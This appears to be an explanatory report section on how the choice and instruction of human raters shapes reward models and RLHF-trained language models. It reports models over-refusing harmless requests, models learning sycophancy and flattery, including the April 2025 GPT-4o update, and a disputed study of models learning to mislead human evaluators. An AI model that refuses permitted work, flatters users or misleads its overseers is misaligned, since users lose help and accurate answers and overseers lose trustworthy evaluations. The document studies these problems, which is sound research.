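Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for the whole dataset. This version of kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. They credit the result to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying ratings.

Before calculating the final labels, Nvidia discarded every comparison that any rater had called invalid. For each remaining comparison, it kept only the three ratings closest to one another, and it dropped the comparison if those three were more than two points apart. It then averaged the three ratings and rounded the result to a whole number.

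Suppose five engineers compare the two median functions from earlier on a scale from −3 (the short, correct answer A is much better) to +3 (the heavily commented, faulty answer B is much better). Two of them run the code, find the bug and give −3 and −2. The other three only read the code and give +2, +2 and +1. The rule keeps the three closest ratings, which are the positive ones, so the published label is +2 in favour of the faulty function, and the ratings from the two engineers who found the bug are dropped. In other cases the same rule improves the label by removing a careless rater, but kappa looks equally good in both cases because the remaining ratings agree closely.

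It is hard to say how much the filtering increased agreement between raters. Zhang and colleagues kept all the ratings in HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, and found a weighted kappa of 0.389. Wang and colleagues report 0.878 for the filtered HelpSteer2-Preference. Some of that difference may come from the format, because the 0.389 is based on separate scores for each response and the 0.878 on direct comparisons.

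Agreement also did not rise with the requirements. It was 0.897 for code, 0.894 for science and 0.896 for the general part, so the published figures give no evidence that requiring engineering experience made raters more consistent.

### What the reward models learned

Nvidia trained its reward models from Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on two benchmarks that measure how often a reward model scores a correct response above an incorrect one. The model trained on the general, science and code parts together reached 79.9% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. The best scores in the papers that introduced those benchmarks were 70.1% and 64.3%.

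The raters cannot explain all of that gain. When Wang and colleagues trained the same starting model on HelpSteer2-Preference, it scored 77.3% and 68.6%, so the new data added 2.6 and 5.1 points. The new data also had different prompts, instructions and response-generating models, and about three and a half times as many comparisons. Any of these differences could have helped, and Nvidia did not ask people without the required experience to judge the same pairs.

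The paper breaks the results down by part, and the engineers' labels do surprisingly badly on code. The table shows the percentage correct. The "easy" and "hard" columns cover all the subjects in RM-Bench, not only code. The correct response is the longer or more heavily formatted one in easy pairs, and the shorter or more plainly formatted one in hard pairs.

| Training data | RM-Bench, code | JudgeBench, coding | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
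|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 65.5 | 54.8 | 94.0 | 52.2 |
| Science only | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.6 | 70.1 |
| General only | 63.1 | 59.5 | 90.4 | 67.5 |
| Multilingual only | 66.8 | 59.5 | 86.5 | 80.0 |
| General, science and code | 69.3 | 66.7 | 92.1 | 71.1 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 63.7 | 54.8 | 91.0 | 64.5 |

The model trained only on engineers' judgements of code was worse at recognising correct code than the model trained only on science graduates' judgements of science, even though the science part of the dataset was little more than half the size of the code part. The code-trained model was barely better than the one trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of about the same size from which Nvidia had excluded coding prompts. Removing the code part from the full dataset left the JudgeBench coding score unchanged at 71.4% and raised the RM-Bench code score from 66.1% to 68.4%.

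The JudgeBench scores should be read with some caution. They differ by multiples of about 2.4 points, which implies only 42 coding questions. The 12-point gap between the science and code models is therefore a difference of five questions.

The last two columns suggest what went wrong. The code-only model did best of all when the correct response was also the longer or more formatted one, but barely beat chance when it was not. Wang and colleagues suspect a mismatch between the labels and the tests, because the benchmarks test only correctness, while Nvidia told the engineers to weigh comments and style as well. If so, the model learned what Nvidia had asked for. Alternatively, the engineers may have missed bugs, which the results do not rule out.

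The instruction about comments would be a problem even with perfect bug-finding, because experienced programmers disagree about commenting. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 73 software experts rate pairs of Python programs that solved the same problem but differed in one respect, such as readability or the amount of commenting. Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale. Their ratings differed by 1.74 points on average, and by 1.93 when the programs differed in commenting, close to the 1.94 expected if two people chose ratings at random.

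Mokhova and colleagues asked for personal preferences, whereas Nvidia gave its engineers guidelines, which may have led the engineers to agree more. If so, their shared standard came from the guidelines, not from their experience. Nvidia's study included no non-experts, so it does not show whether crowdworkers would disagree more.

### From the reward model to the finished model

Nvidia also used three of its reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the language model's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the general, science and code reward model, and to 80.7 with an older reward model from the HelpSteer2 project. On the coding tasks in WildBench, another benchmark, its score rose from 51.7 to 62.0 with the newer reward model and to 57.6 with the older one.

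This is the closest the project comes to showing that using engineers as raters improved a finished model. But other things changed along with the raters, including the model from which Nvidia built the reward model, so the comparison can't isolate the engineers' effect. AI raters also scored the responses on these benchmarks, and they may give higher scores to the same thorough comments that the engineers were told to look for.

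Of the three reward models, the multilingual one scored highest on RM-Bench, at 82.4%, but the finished model trained with it was the weakest, scoring 69.8 on Arena Hard. A developer comparing rater pools would therefore also need to train and compare the finished models, because a reward model's accuracy on one benchmark can be misleading.

Newer reward models for code have passed these results, and some rely much less on hired raters. For *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) gathered more than 350,000 pairs of programs, many from changes developers had made to real projects on GitHub. They treat the version after an accepted change as better than the one before, so the judgement comes from programmers working on their own code. Their largest reward model picked the better program in 94.3% of tests of correctness and 87.6% of tests of readability and maintainability. An Nvidia reward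 model with 70 billion parameters, also based on Llama 3.3, scored 88.8% and 65.8%. Part of the benchmark came from the same process as the Themis training data, which probably favours the Themis models.

Paul and colleagues also tested a version of Coyne's advice to separate the dimensions of a judgement. They trained one reward model with a written statement of the quality it should score, such as security or correctness, and another without one. The model with the statement was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the other. They got this modest gain without matching different raters to different qualities.

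### The missing experiment

None of these projects trained separate reward models on experts' and crowdworkers' labels for the same items, and no clean experiment of this kind seems to exist for code, medicine or writing. Zhang and colleagues and Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, but they combined the experts' and crowdworkers' labels. Kaufmann and colleagues trained theirs to treat a preference as stronger when more of the four raters shared it, which improved its score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3.0 points. In writing, *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes reward models that learned from edits to texts, which nine professional writers then helped to validate. It also doesn't show how the models would have differed if they had learned from a different group's labels.

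One obstacle is that few datasets record who gave which label. Jha tried to add PRISM and HelpSteer2 to the reanalysis but could not, because only one person had rated each PRISM conversation and Nvidia had published HelpSteer2 without identifying its raters.

MultiPref could support a first attempt, but its definition of an expert is uncertain, which would limit the conclusions. In a better experiment, both pools would judge the same pairs of responses, with the same instructions, tools, time, and number of raters per pair. The researchers would train one reward model on each pool's labels, using the same starting model and settings. They would also report results without filtering, because a rule like Nvidia's removes more data from whichever pool is less consistent.

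Two reward models can differ by chance. Researchers could measure how much by splitting one pool of raters at random, training a reward model on each half and comparing the two models. A difference between the expert and crowdworker models would suggest a real effect only if it were clearly larger than the difference between the two halves.

Training reward models on expert and crowdworker labels, with datasets of several sizes, would help separate random error from shared error. The gap between the two kinds of model should shrink as the data grow if crowdworkers just make more random errors than experts, but not if they share a mistake that experts avoid.

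The result may also depend on the starting model. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that in many cases existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters, so only the highest-quality labels can improve them further. If so, an experiment that began with a weak model could overstate how useful crowdworkers would be to a leading developer.

Neither pool's labels can fairly test the two reward models, because each model would have an advantage on labels from its own pool. For code, the researchers could instead run programs against hidden tests, and for medicine they could use cases with a confirmed diagnosis. Literary quality has no comparable check, so the experiment could show how the two reward models differ, but someone would still have to decide whose taste the finished model should follow.

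## What does a model learn when raters cannot see its mistakes?

Hidden tests can reveal bugs that raters missed, but ordinary RLHF does not include such tests, so the model learns only from the errors its raters noticed.

### A bug that simple tests miss

Suppose a user asks for a function that says whether a year is a leap year. Program A correctly requires the year to be divisible by 4, and century years to be divisible by 400 as well. Program B checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. Both look clean, and both are right about 2023 and 2024. B is wrong about 1900 and 2100, but it makes only three mistakes in any 400 consecutive years.

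A rater who tries a few recent years will see no difference between the two programs. If they are equally readable, raters will choose each about half the time, and the reward model will fit those choices best by giving both the same reward. Reinforcement learning will then not favor the correct program.

But B is shorter, so raters may find it easier to read. If 60% of them choose it, the Bradley–Terry formula with β set to 1 gives B a lead of about 0.41 in reward, and training now favours leaving out the century rule. Hiring more raters of the same kind would not help, because they would tend to make the same error.

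A few careful raters could change the result. Suppose some raters test 1900 and always choose A, while the rest still choose B 60% of the time. Each program wins half the comparisons when one rater in six is careful, and A wins 60% when one in three is. If 90% of the other raters preferred B, 44% of the pool would have to be careful for A to win half. The reward model must also be able to detect whether a program's text is missing the rule.

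Reinforcement learning can make a model strongly favour an output that was only mildly preferred. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal case, in which training finds the best balance between reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In that case, training multiplies the odds of writing B instead of A by exp(reward gap ÷ penalty weight). A model that began by writing each program half the time would write B 60% of the time with a penalty weight of 1, and 88% with a weight of 0.2. Stiennon and colleagues used a weight of 0.05, for which the formula gives more than 99.9%, although real training may stop well short of the ideal.

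The starting model matters too. If it wrote B only 1% of the time, a weight of 0.2 would raise that to about 7%.

### The summarisation model that learned to copy

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a problem of this kind that OpenAI met in 2019. Raters hired through Scale AI chose the best of four summaries. After training on 60,000 of these choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from its source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked them less than summaries from a simple rule that copied the source's first three sentences.

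The advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each type, and the copying model was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The researchers told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, so in a sense the model did what the researchers had asked.

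However, the researchers did not think accuracy explained why raters preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people. They suspected some raters mainly checked for copying, because it was a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. OpenAI was also collecting judgements continuously during training, so a careless rater's choices could reach the reward model before anyone noticed.

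For their follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues supervised raters much more closely and sent them large batches of comparisons. During paid training, new raters sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. About 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so OpenAI could compare raters. Raters could discuss hard cases in a chat room, at office hours or on video calls. OpenAI dismissed the weakest performers.

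Raters also had to write down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post. Someone who has read the post can fill in whatever an unclear summary leaves out, so this step made ambiguities easier to notice.

The table compares agreement on Reddit summaries in the two projects. The 2020 raters chose between two summaries instead of four, which makes chance agreement more likely, so the columns headed "corrected" give kappa.

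| Who is compared | 2019, agreement | 2019, corrected | 2020, agreement | 2020, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a rater | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |
| Two raters | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |

(The main text of the 2019 paper gives 46% for researchers and raters, but the appendix that explains the measurement gives 38% and reports 46% for pairs of raters.)

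After the correction, researchers agreed with each other about equally often in both projects, but raters' judgments came much closer to the researchers'. The 77% comes from comparisons between summaries by a single model. Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73% for the full training data, which is still a large improvement.

Closer supervision probably explains much of the higher agreement. Its effect on the finished summaries is harder to judge, because the 2020 project also used larger models and a different training setup.

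### Confident wording

Summaries are fairly easy to check, because the rater has the source. Checking a factual claim takes more work, and raters may rely on how confident it sounds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this by telling language models to answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

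| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones. Crowdworkers ranked the two the other way round, marking errors in assertive answers less than a third as often. Their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so they could have found at least some of these errors.

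The researchers were not domain experts, and they knew what the experiment was about. Their advantage over the crowdworkers may have been time and motivation. If so, paying crowdworkers to check more thoroughly might work about as well as hiring specialists. The way judgements were combined may also have hidden some errors. In the main version of the experiment, Hosking and colleagues took the most common verdict among several crowdworkers, which discards an error that only one person notices.

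Overall ratings had a similar weakness. A separate group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the score the most, while factual errors had much less effect. Assertiveness and perceived quality were strongly correlated (0.68), so a reward model trained on such scores could learn to reward assertiveness.

There is some evidence that finished models learn to sound assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere when raters judged the two equal in quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

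### Agreement with the user

Raters may also miss an error because they believe it themselves. Someone who thinks every fourth year is a leap year will probably prefer Program B, and may mark down an answer that explains the century rule. Such ratings are one possible cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse users' beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this preference in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these features and were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

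Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win. Even the strongest feature, however, changed a response's chance of winning by only about six percentage points. In a separate test, people tended to prefer truthful corrections to well-written answers that confirmed a user's mistake, but they did not do so reliably.

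The crowdworkers in Anthropic's data judged replies to their own messages, so "the user's beliefs" were often the rater's own. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this makes sycophancy worse and that having a different person judge the replies would weaken the bias, but they did not test the idea.

Researchers tested whether existing reward models favour responses that agree with the user. For each question, they wrote a prompt in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. They generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

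When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and fell on the others. A developer could therefore find problem areas before training by measuring where the reward model favours agreement. But these reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, so raters' choices do not always push a model towards flattery.

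*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the effect varies considerably between datasets. The researchers used an AI grader to judge how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. A positive figure in the table means that raters tended to choose the more agreeable response.

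| Dataset and raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data, crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, people in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate. The +23.4 for Chatbot Arena is worrying because voters there often chose the response that supported an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Raters for Community Alignment slightly favored responses that did not support such claims. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the choice of raters cannot explain the whole difference. Even so, these results suggest that not every rater pool will reward sycophancy.

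Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a reward model can learn the wrong lesson from sound judgements. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly choose responses that agree with them, and the model may learn to favour agreement in general. Developers could reduce this risk by adding more examples of users who are wrong, if raters can recognise the mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update

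In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

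Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced staff who knew how the company wanted its models to behave, said that the new model felt slightly off. They had not specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

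The update finished rolling out on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but the user may not know whether the answer was correct or the advice sensible. The button is still useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI gave approval too much weight compared with signals that could reveal other problems. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the case does not show how much sycophancy the buttons alone would have caused.

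*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar conflict between approval and honesty. After RLHF, the share of a model's answers that received the top rating from evaluators rose sharply, to more than 80%. In a test based on an online marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading.

### A disputed experiment on human evaluators

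Training that rewards whatever gets past raters may make a model's errors harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct rose by 18.3 percentage points on programming tasks and 24.1 points on reading questions.

A later post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts doubt on the reading result. It reports that the original code cut the reading passages so short that, in about 86–88% of examples, the model did not receive enough text to work out the answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could not check whether an answer was right.

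Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the reading experiment with the full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. This time, training raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passages made a large difference.

They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or the version of the experiment that produced the 24.1-point figure, although that version had the same flaw. They also did not rerun the programming experiment, where the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. This is less severe but could still have affected the result.

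The original figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF weakens human checking. The critique supports the narrower claim that a model is more likely to become accurate when the source of its reward has the information needed to recognise a correct answer. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and cite production systems trained on users' feedback as cases where this has happened.

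### Helping raters find errors

Developers can replace raters who miss errors, or give them better tools. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reads a program and writes comments about possible bugs.

OpenAI created training examples by having contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by a model and describe each bug. Raters then compared critiques of the code, and OpenAI used their choices to train the critic through RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, the researchers could check whether a critique had found them.

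On naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the critic's critiques to human-written ones in 63% of cases, and the critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that earlier raters had marked as flawless. Most of those tasks did not involve code, so raters were evidently missing errors outside programming too.

CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. The researchers could adjust it to find more real problems, but this also produced more false alarms. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so the rater's main contribution was to filter its warnings.

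That contribution can be valuable when most programs are correct. Suppose 100 of 1,000 programs have a bug, and a critic flags 80 of them along with 90 of the 900 correct programs. A rater who accepts every warning will reject more good programs than bad ones. A rater who tests each warning and dismisses two thirds of the false alarms will reject only 30 good programs and still catch the 80 bad ones.

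Random false alarms from a critic should do little harm in training. But if the critic repeatedly flags a correct but unusual way of writing code, the model could learn to avoid it. Raters who use the same critic may also all copy its mistakes, so their errors would no longer be independent.

Other research suggests that raters can trust an assistant too much. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), cited by Hosking and colleagues, found that people over-rely on a language model's explanations when these are convincing but wrong. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study of ways to help people check facts, found that showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led to over-reliance, while showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

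### How close can assisted raters get to experts?

Assistance works best when a rater can confirm an error once someone has pointed it out. If a critic says that the leap-year function fails for 1900, a rater with basic programming knowledge can run it for that year and check. This closes most of the gap between the rater and an expert on that question, because the expert's advantage was knowing what to test.

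A critic is less useful when confirming the error also requires expertise. Suppose a critic warns that two drugs interact dangerously. A crowdworker may find a reliable source that settles the matter. If not, they may not know whether the warning applies at a given dose or to a patient with kidney disease, and would have to trust either the answer or the critic. A doctor could judge between them.

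An experiment with debates gives some idea of how much help is possible. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they had not read. People were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time when two language models argued for opposite answers. The correct answers came from people who had read the whole story with no time limit. If those readers count as experts with a perfect score, the debates closed 28 of the 40 points between them and the unaided judges.

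That is a large gain, but these experts had the advantage of having read a story, and the debaters could quote the relevant parts. A doctor's or engineer's training is harder to convey in a few quotations. Wen and colleagues add that most research on assisting raters has not tested whether the assistance works on subtle, misleading errors, which raters most need help to find.

Assistance from a critic therefore looks like a good substitute for expertise when raters can test the work, as with code, and a weaker one when they have to trust the critic. McAleese and colleagues measured how many bugs assisted reviewers found. They did not train one model on assisted raters' judgements and another on experts' to see which made fewer mistakes. Until someone makes that comparison, a developer could use critics to look for more errors and send domain experts the warnings that ordinary raters cannot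 check.

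## What changes when raters are chosen for sensitivity to harm?

Raters can miss harmful content just as they can miss bugs, but they can also flag safe answers as harmful. A rater who flags many answers may be good at recognising harm or may just flag readily, and a model learns different things from each kind of rater.

### Noticing harm and raising the alarm

Suppose three raters judge the same 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful and 900 are harmless.

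| Rater | Harmful answers caught | Harmful answers missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 18 | 77% |
| B | 95 | 5 | 180 | 35% |
| C | 95 | 5 | 18 | 84% |

B catches far more harm than A, but about two thirds of B's flags are false alarms, so B may not be the more sensitive rater. C catches as much harm as B and raises as few false alarms as A.

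*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) applies signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, to people who label bullying and harassment. In this theory, a labeller weighs the evidence that a post breaks the rules and flags the post once the evidence passes some threshold. Two labellers can therefore differ in how well they tell posts that break the rules from posts that don't, or only in how much evidence they want before flagging.

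*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper about when language models should act, gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 98% becomes about 2. The measure d′ shows how well a rater tells harmful answers from harmless ones. The measure c is the rater's threshold, and a higher value means the rater is more reluctant to flag an answer.

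The values of d′ are 2.3 for A, 2.5 for B and 3.7 for C. B is barely better than A at recognising harm, and differs mainly in having a lower threshold for flagging (−0.4, against 0.9 for A). If A flagged readily enough to raise false alarms on 20% of harmless answers, A would catch about 93% of the harmful ones. If B were as cautious about flagging as A is now, B would catch only about 67%.

So a developer could make A behave much like B just by changing the instructions, but either would need better knowledge or closer reading to match C. These estimates assume that the evidence for harmful and harmless answers follows two bell curves of equal width, which may not hold for real raters.

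### How false alarms teach refusal

Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The model produces two responses, the correct command and a polite refusal. If rater B reacts to the word "kill" and picks the refusal, the developer stores it as the better response. Enough comparisons like this will teach the model over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests.

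How much the model learns depends on where B's false alarms fall. If they were scattered at random, the helpful answer would still beat the refusal about 80% of the time, and the reward model would score it higher. But B is more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose 200 of the 900 harmless answers are about alarming subjects, and all 180 false alarms occur there. B then rejects 90% of the answers on those subjects. If the alternative is always a refusal, the Bradley–Terry formula with β set to 1 gives refusals a reward about 2.2 higher than the answers.

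C's 18 false alarms do much less damage. Even if they all fall on the same 200 answers, the helpful answer wins 91% of the time, so a screening test should be designed to select raters like C.

Raters like A cause the opposite problem. If most of the 40 harmful answers they miss are politely worded, for example, the model may learn that harmful advice is acceptable in a polite tone.

### Testing for the right kind of sensitivity

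An agreement score like the one in OpenAI's screening test can't reliably distinguish the three raters. On the 1,000 answers above, A scores 94%, B scores about 82%, and a rater who never flags anything scores 90%, so all three would pass OpenAI's 75% cutoff. On a test where half of the answers are harmful, A scores 79% and B about 88%, so both would still pass, while the rater who never flags anything would score 50% and fail.

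A better test would report misses and false alarms separately. It would also include plenty of harmless answers on alarming subjects, since B gets those wrong and C gets them right.

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) propose two measures for raters who score harm on a scale. The first shows whether a rater gives violations higher scores than harmless items. The second shows whether a real violation becomes more likely with each step up the scale. A rater who uses only the two ends of the scale can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. The researchers warn that raters' habits in using a scale can pass into training data and lead models to refuse harmless requests.

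Any test of raters' sensitivity to harm needs a standard for what counts as harmful, and the choice of standard can change who looks sensitive. Mishra and colleagues applied their measures to ratings of AI-generated images. Groups of Black raters had the lowest scores on both measures when the standard came from the rest of the crowd, but not when it came from trained raters following detailed guidelines. They suggest that the crowd may have overlooked harms that Black raters recognised and the guidelines covered. They advise developers to pick the most responsive raters within every group, and not to use the measures to exclude groups. They did not train a model on ratings from the raters they would have picked.

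Developers may also be able to train people to become more like C. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), a study of safety labels for driving, suggests that people can learn to label threats consistently from examples that show what does and doesn't count as a threat. However, the project trained only researchers this way, so it is uncertain how well the training would work for ordinary raters.

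### Instructions can outweigh selection

Raters' ability to recognise harm affects a model only if their instructions let them act on it. During InstructGPT's training, OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness first, even when a request was potentially harmful. A rater could therefore notice that an answer was dangerous and still have to prefer it. For the final evaluation, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because, as Ouyang and colleagues write, "this is what we really care about".

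The finished model behaved much as those instructions would suggest. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when asked to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The researchers say perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they usually do what the user asks, even if that could cause real-world harm.

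OpenAI did not train a second model with the same raters told to put harmlessness first, so the effect of the raters' instructions is uncertain. A model that is better at following instructions will also be better at following a request to be toxic. Still, carefully screening raters for sensitivity to harm did not produce a model that reliably declined harmful requests.

The same paper has a milder example of instructions shaping behaviour. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that the result couldn't be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about the limits of the model's knowledge.

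Vague instructions leave each rater to decide what harm means. OpenAI at first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because they had to speculate about how someone would use the output. It asked instead about specific problems, such as whether an output contained violent content or insulted a protected group. Ghafouri and colleagues also note that raters may share the same values but understand "harmless" differently. They recommend stating which quality takes priority and letting raters answer "unsure" without penalty.

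### Refusals that win by default

A model can also learn to over-refuse from raters who make no mistakes. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues collected harmlessness data by asking crowdworkers to provoke a model into bad behaviour and pick the more harmful of two responses. The other response became the preferred one in training.

Early in the project, many of the resulting models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. They recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a model can score very well on harmful requests by saying something like "I can't answer that", which is much easier to learn than giving useful help.

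Even a rater like C would not have prevented this, because raters were asked only which response was worse. Models could learn from the data what to avoid, but it contained few examples of an excellent response to a harmful request, such as one that explains the danger and tries to talk the user out of it.

Anthropic partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. Its later models, trained on both kinds of data, were very helpful and much less harmful than models trained only for helpfulness. The researchers also recommend asking raters for the best response. This is difficult because some crowdworkers in early trials got confused when they had to provoke harmful behaviour and choose the least harmful response at the same time.

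*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more extreme version of the problem at OpenAI. The raters knew OpenAI's safety policies and had spent several months labelling similar prompts. For each prompt, they collected four responses and scored them from 1 to 7, using detailed guidelines. The first model trained with their data refused every harmless request in the researchers' evaluation set.

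This happened because OpenAI had asked for varied responses to each prompt but had not specified how often a harmless request should come with an example of a bad refusal. Only a third of harmless requests did. The data therefore had three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and the reward model gave a needless refusal almost the same score as a helpful answer. The safety data had this effect even though it made up just 1% of the reward model's training data.

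The researchers fixed the data by adding a refusal as one of the poor responses to every harmless request, and trained a new model. Members of the team then judged its responses alongside those of two other models, without knowing which model had written each one.

| Training data | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judgements only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
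| Helpfulness judgements and corrected safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Helpfulness judgements and rewards from written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Even with the corrected data, raters' safety judgements made the model refuse about 15% of harmless requests, up from 2%. The problem was smaller on XSTest, a public set of harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to kill a Python process. The model answered 95.5% of these, compared with 99.5% for the model trained only for helpfulness. Mu and colleagues did not measure how often individual raters flagged harmless requests, so the remaining over-refusal could come partly from the raters and partly from the mix of examples.

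They do report one shared mistake. In an experiment with requests about self-harm, some raters favoured responses that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere. These raters were trying to protect people, but neither their knowledge nor their instructions covered users in other countries.

### What recent experiments add

The most direct evidence that the choice of raters changes a model's harmfulness comes from Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. They then trained separate versions of seven language models on men's ratings and on an equal number of women's ratings. The models trained on women's ratings were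 about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's.

This sort of experiment is missing for domain experts and crowdworkers. But the study had no independent standard of toxicity to check the raters against, so it does not show whether the women noticed more real harm, as C does, or had a lower threshold, as B does. It also did not test whether the less toxic models refused more harmless requests. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' toxicity, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time.

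How the researchers combined ratings had a larger effect than whether the raters were men or women. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, compared with 16 for training on majority votes. One explanation is that a majority vote ignores a harm that only one rater flags, which would lose much of the benefit of choosing raters who notice what others miss. Using every rating also provides more data, but that is probably not the main reason, since averaging the ratings for each response reduced toxicity by almost as much (23 points).

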